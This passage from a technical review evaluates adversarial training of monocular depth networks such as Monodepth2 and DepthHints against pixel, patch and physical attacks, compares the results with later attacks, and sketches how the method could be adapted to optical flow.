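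Fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary KITTI images. Mean error rose about 2% for Monodepth2, from 2.125 to 2.160 metres, and about 5% for DepthHints, from 2.021 to 2.123 metres. RAFT's accuracy fell far more when Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned it on faint perturbations. One possible reason for the difference is that the attack here changes only the pasted car, so most of each training image is a normal street. Training Monodepth2 from scratch took about 70 hours and protected it better, especially against strong attacks, but its error on ordinary images was 2.468 metres, 16% above the original model's.

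### Does the $L_0$ bound help against patches?

Training with the $L_0$ attack helps most when the attacker may change many pixels completely. When the attacker changes a third of the pixels, the $L_0$-trained network is off by 0.52 metres and the PGD-trained one by 4.32 metres. Against PGD attacks, the two networks perform similarly, though the $L_0$-trained one does slightly better at the highest attack strength.

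Against the patch, the two versions of each network perform almost equally, with errors of 0.39 and 0.40 metres for Monodepth2 and 0.46 metres for both versions of DepthHints. The argument for the $L_0$ bound is that it resembles a physical patch more closely, but in this test a limit on strength protected the networks just as well. That limit was five times the highest one in Schrodi and colleagues' training, so the result doesn't show that training on faint changes protects against patches.

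The patch may have been too weak to show a difference between the two. It follows Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), *Monocular Depth Estimators*, and is designed to disrupt the network's internal features instead of maximising the depth error. It covered a tenth of the car but caused an error of only 0.70 metres on the original DepthHints.

Later attacks are much stronger. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) optimise a patch's shape and position along with its colours. They also optimise it to push depth estimates outside the patch towards the attacker's target, so that the effect spreads across the car. With a patch on a ninth of the car, the original Monodepth2 misjudged the car's distance by 19.18 metres on average. The figure from Cheng and colleagues was 2.71 metres. They used different scenes and distances,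 but a gap this wide suggests that their patch was far from the worst possible.

### How new were the test attacks?

All the attacks in the table were re-optimised against the hardened networks. They varied in method, in how many pixels they changed and in how much they changed them. These tests were harder than those faced by most of the stereo and flow networks in the earlier sections.

Cheng and colleagues also tested perturbations made for one network on the others. In the hardened network, the $L_0$ perturbation made for the original Monodepth2 and a new one made for that network each cause an error of 0.25 metres. In the network trained with pseudo-labels, the known perturbation causes an error of 0.55 metres and the new one 0.94. The difference was larger in the stereo experiments, where new attacks did several times as much damage as known ones.

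Either the hardened network has no large weakness left for this kind of attack, or the optimiser failed to find one. A perturbation made for the pseudo-label network causes an error of 0.29 metres in the hardened network, slightly more than the perturbation made for the hardened network itself. This suggests the optimiser failed, because with full access to the weights it should have found a perturbation at least as effective, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

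The gradients appear to be informative. Square Attack, which doesn't use them, causes an error of 0.42 metres when it can change each pixel by up to 0.1, compared with 1.53 metres for PGD, which does. But Square Attack was limited to 5,000 queries, which is very few. *BadPart* (2024), a later attack by some of the same researchers, also works without gradients. Against the original Monodepth2, it raised the network's error under the patch to 2.0 metres after 5,000 queries, 12.3 after 30,000 and 88.9 after 800,000. *BadPart* wasn't tested on the hardened networks.

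The PGD attacks took ten steps. Cheng and colleagues report the same number for a related attack that they used only in tests, so the test attacks presumably took no more steps than those in training. Rao and colleagues' image classifier looked robust until they attacked it with more steps, and the same check would be easy to run here.

The largest gap concerns the object. All the results above are for the black SUV that Cheng and colleagues pasted into the training images. They then attacked the networks with other objects in view, again changing a tenth of the pixels.

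| Object | Original | Hardened | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black SUV (in training) | 6.08 | 0.25 | 96% |
| Blue sedan | 4.26 | 0.65 | 85% |
| White sedan | 4.26 | 1.41 | 67% |
| Grey SUV | 6.38 | 1.57 | 75% |
| Traffic barrier | 4.48 | 1.62 | 64% |

Part of the protection evidently depends on recognising the training car, but most of it carries over to other vehicles. A trainer could probably reduce the difference between vehicles by pasting in many different objects, which takes almost no extra work once the program exists. The pasting itself matters, since the error on the SUV rose from 0.25 to 0.82 metres when Cheng and colleagues perturbed the street images directly instead of pasting in a car.

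### From pasted images to a real car

Cheng and colleagues put a printed patch on the back of a real car and filmed it while driving. The patch leaves a hole in the car in the original network's depth map, but not in the hardened network's. They report images and a video but no error measurements. Both networks received the same footage, so the patch was presumably made for the original network, which makes this a test with a known patch.

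Zhao and colleagues argue that a defence that works against digital attacks will also work against printed ones, since printing, lighting and camera noise weaken a pattern. That is reasonable for a given pattern, but the defence also has to transfer from flat cut-outs of one SUV to solid vehicles with reflections and shadows, and the results for unseen objects show that it can weaken when the object changes. The printed patch was also of a weaker type. When Zhao and colleagues ran that attack's published code in their own digital scenes, it caused an error of 7.19 metres on the original Monodepth2, less than half the error their own patch caused.

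Zhao and colleagues also attacked a hardened network from Cheng's group. They report that their patch did less harm than on the original network, but that the hardened network made considerable errors on clean images. They show this in one figure without numbers, so it's hard to say how much protection remained. The errors on clean images conflict with the small losses on KITTI. They don't say which hardened version they used, but it may have been one of the contrastive versions, which were inaccurate on clean images from the start. Another possible explanation is that their pasted cars looked unlike anything in the KITTI test.

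Other attacks depart further from the training setup. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (2024) wraps a scale model of a car in a printed texture designed for three dimensions, so the flat-board assumption no longer holds. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues project light onto an object and optimise the pattern in the real scene, which makes parts of the object vanish from the depth map. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) concerns attacks on the camera's optics. Cheng and colleagues say that their training may not help with distortions such as a water droplet on the lens.

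Retraining a network on someone else's images can also expose it to data poisoning. In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) alter the training data so that the trained network misestimates the depth of a chosen object.

### Adapting the method to optical flow

The closest evidence comes from Manydepth, a depth network that can also use a cost volume to match the current frame against earlier ones. Hardening reduced its error from 2.68 to 0.30 metres when the attack changed a tenth of the pixels. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the earlier frames also contained the attacked object, so this may have been a weak test of the matching.

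A flow network could use the same loss with a small change. It would receive two attacked frames, $I'_1$ and $I'_2$, and the program would use the resulting flow to reconstruct the clean first frame from the clean second one:

$$\min_\theta\; pe\big(I_1,\, \hat I_1\big), \qquad \hat I_1(\mathbf{x}) = I_2\big(\mathbf{x} + F_\theta(I'_1, I'_2)(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

The attacker now controls part of both input frames, so the inner attack has to paste the same pattern into each and compute gradients through both.

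Object motion complicates the geometry. Cheng and colleagues trained on stereo pairs, in which nothing moves between the two pictures, so depth alone determines where a pixel reappears. In a video, the car may also drive or turn, so the trainer would have to give the board a separate distance, angle and position in each frame. Projecting the board into both frames then gives the exact flow on it. The trainer could use this flow as a label for the car and rely on reconstruction only for the street around it.

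The reconstruction loss needs a mask for occluded pixels. If the pasted car moves 30 pixels to the right, it covers a strip of street that was visible in the first frame. The correct flow for that strip points to pixels that now show the car, so without a mask the loss would penalise the network for a correct answer. The training program knows where the pasted car is in both frames, so it can mask the strip. For cars and pedestrians already in the video, it would have to estimate which pixels become hidden.

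The clean frames are a suitable target only for a patch that moves with the surface behind it, such as a sticker on a car. If the sticker is on the windscreen, training with clean frames as the target would teach the network to output the flow of the road behind it. If the sticker should count as an object, the trainer has to supply its zero flow separately.

Errors at the patch are worth training against even in networks that keep the damage local. The reference attack in *BadPart*, which had full access to PWC-Net's weights, caused an average error of 149 pixels under a patch covering 2% of the image. Averaged over the whole image, this error is only about 3 pixels.
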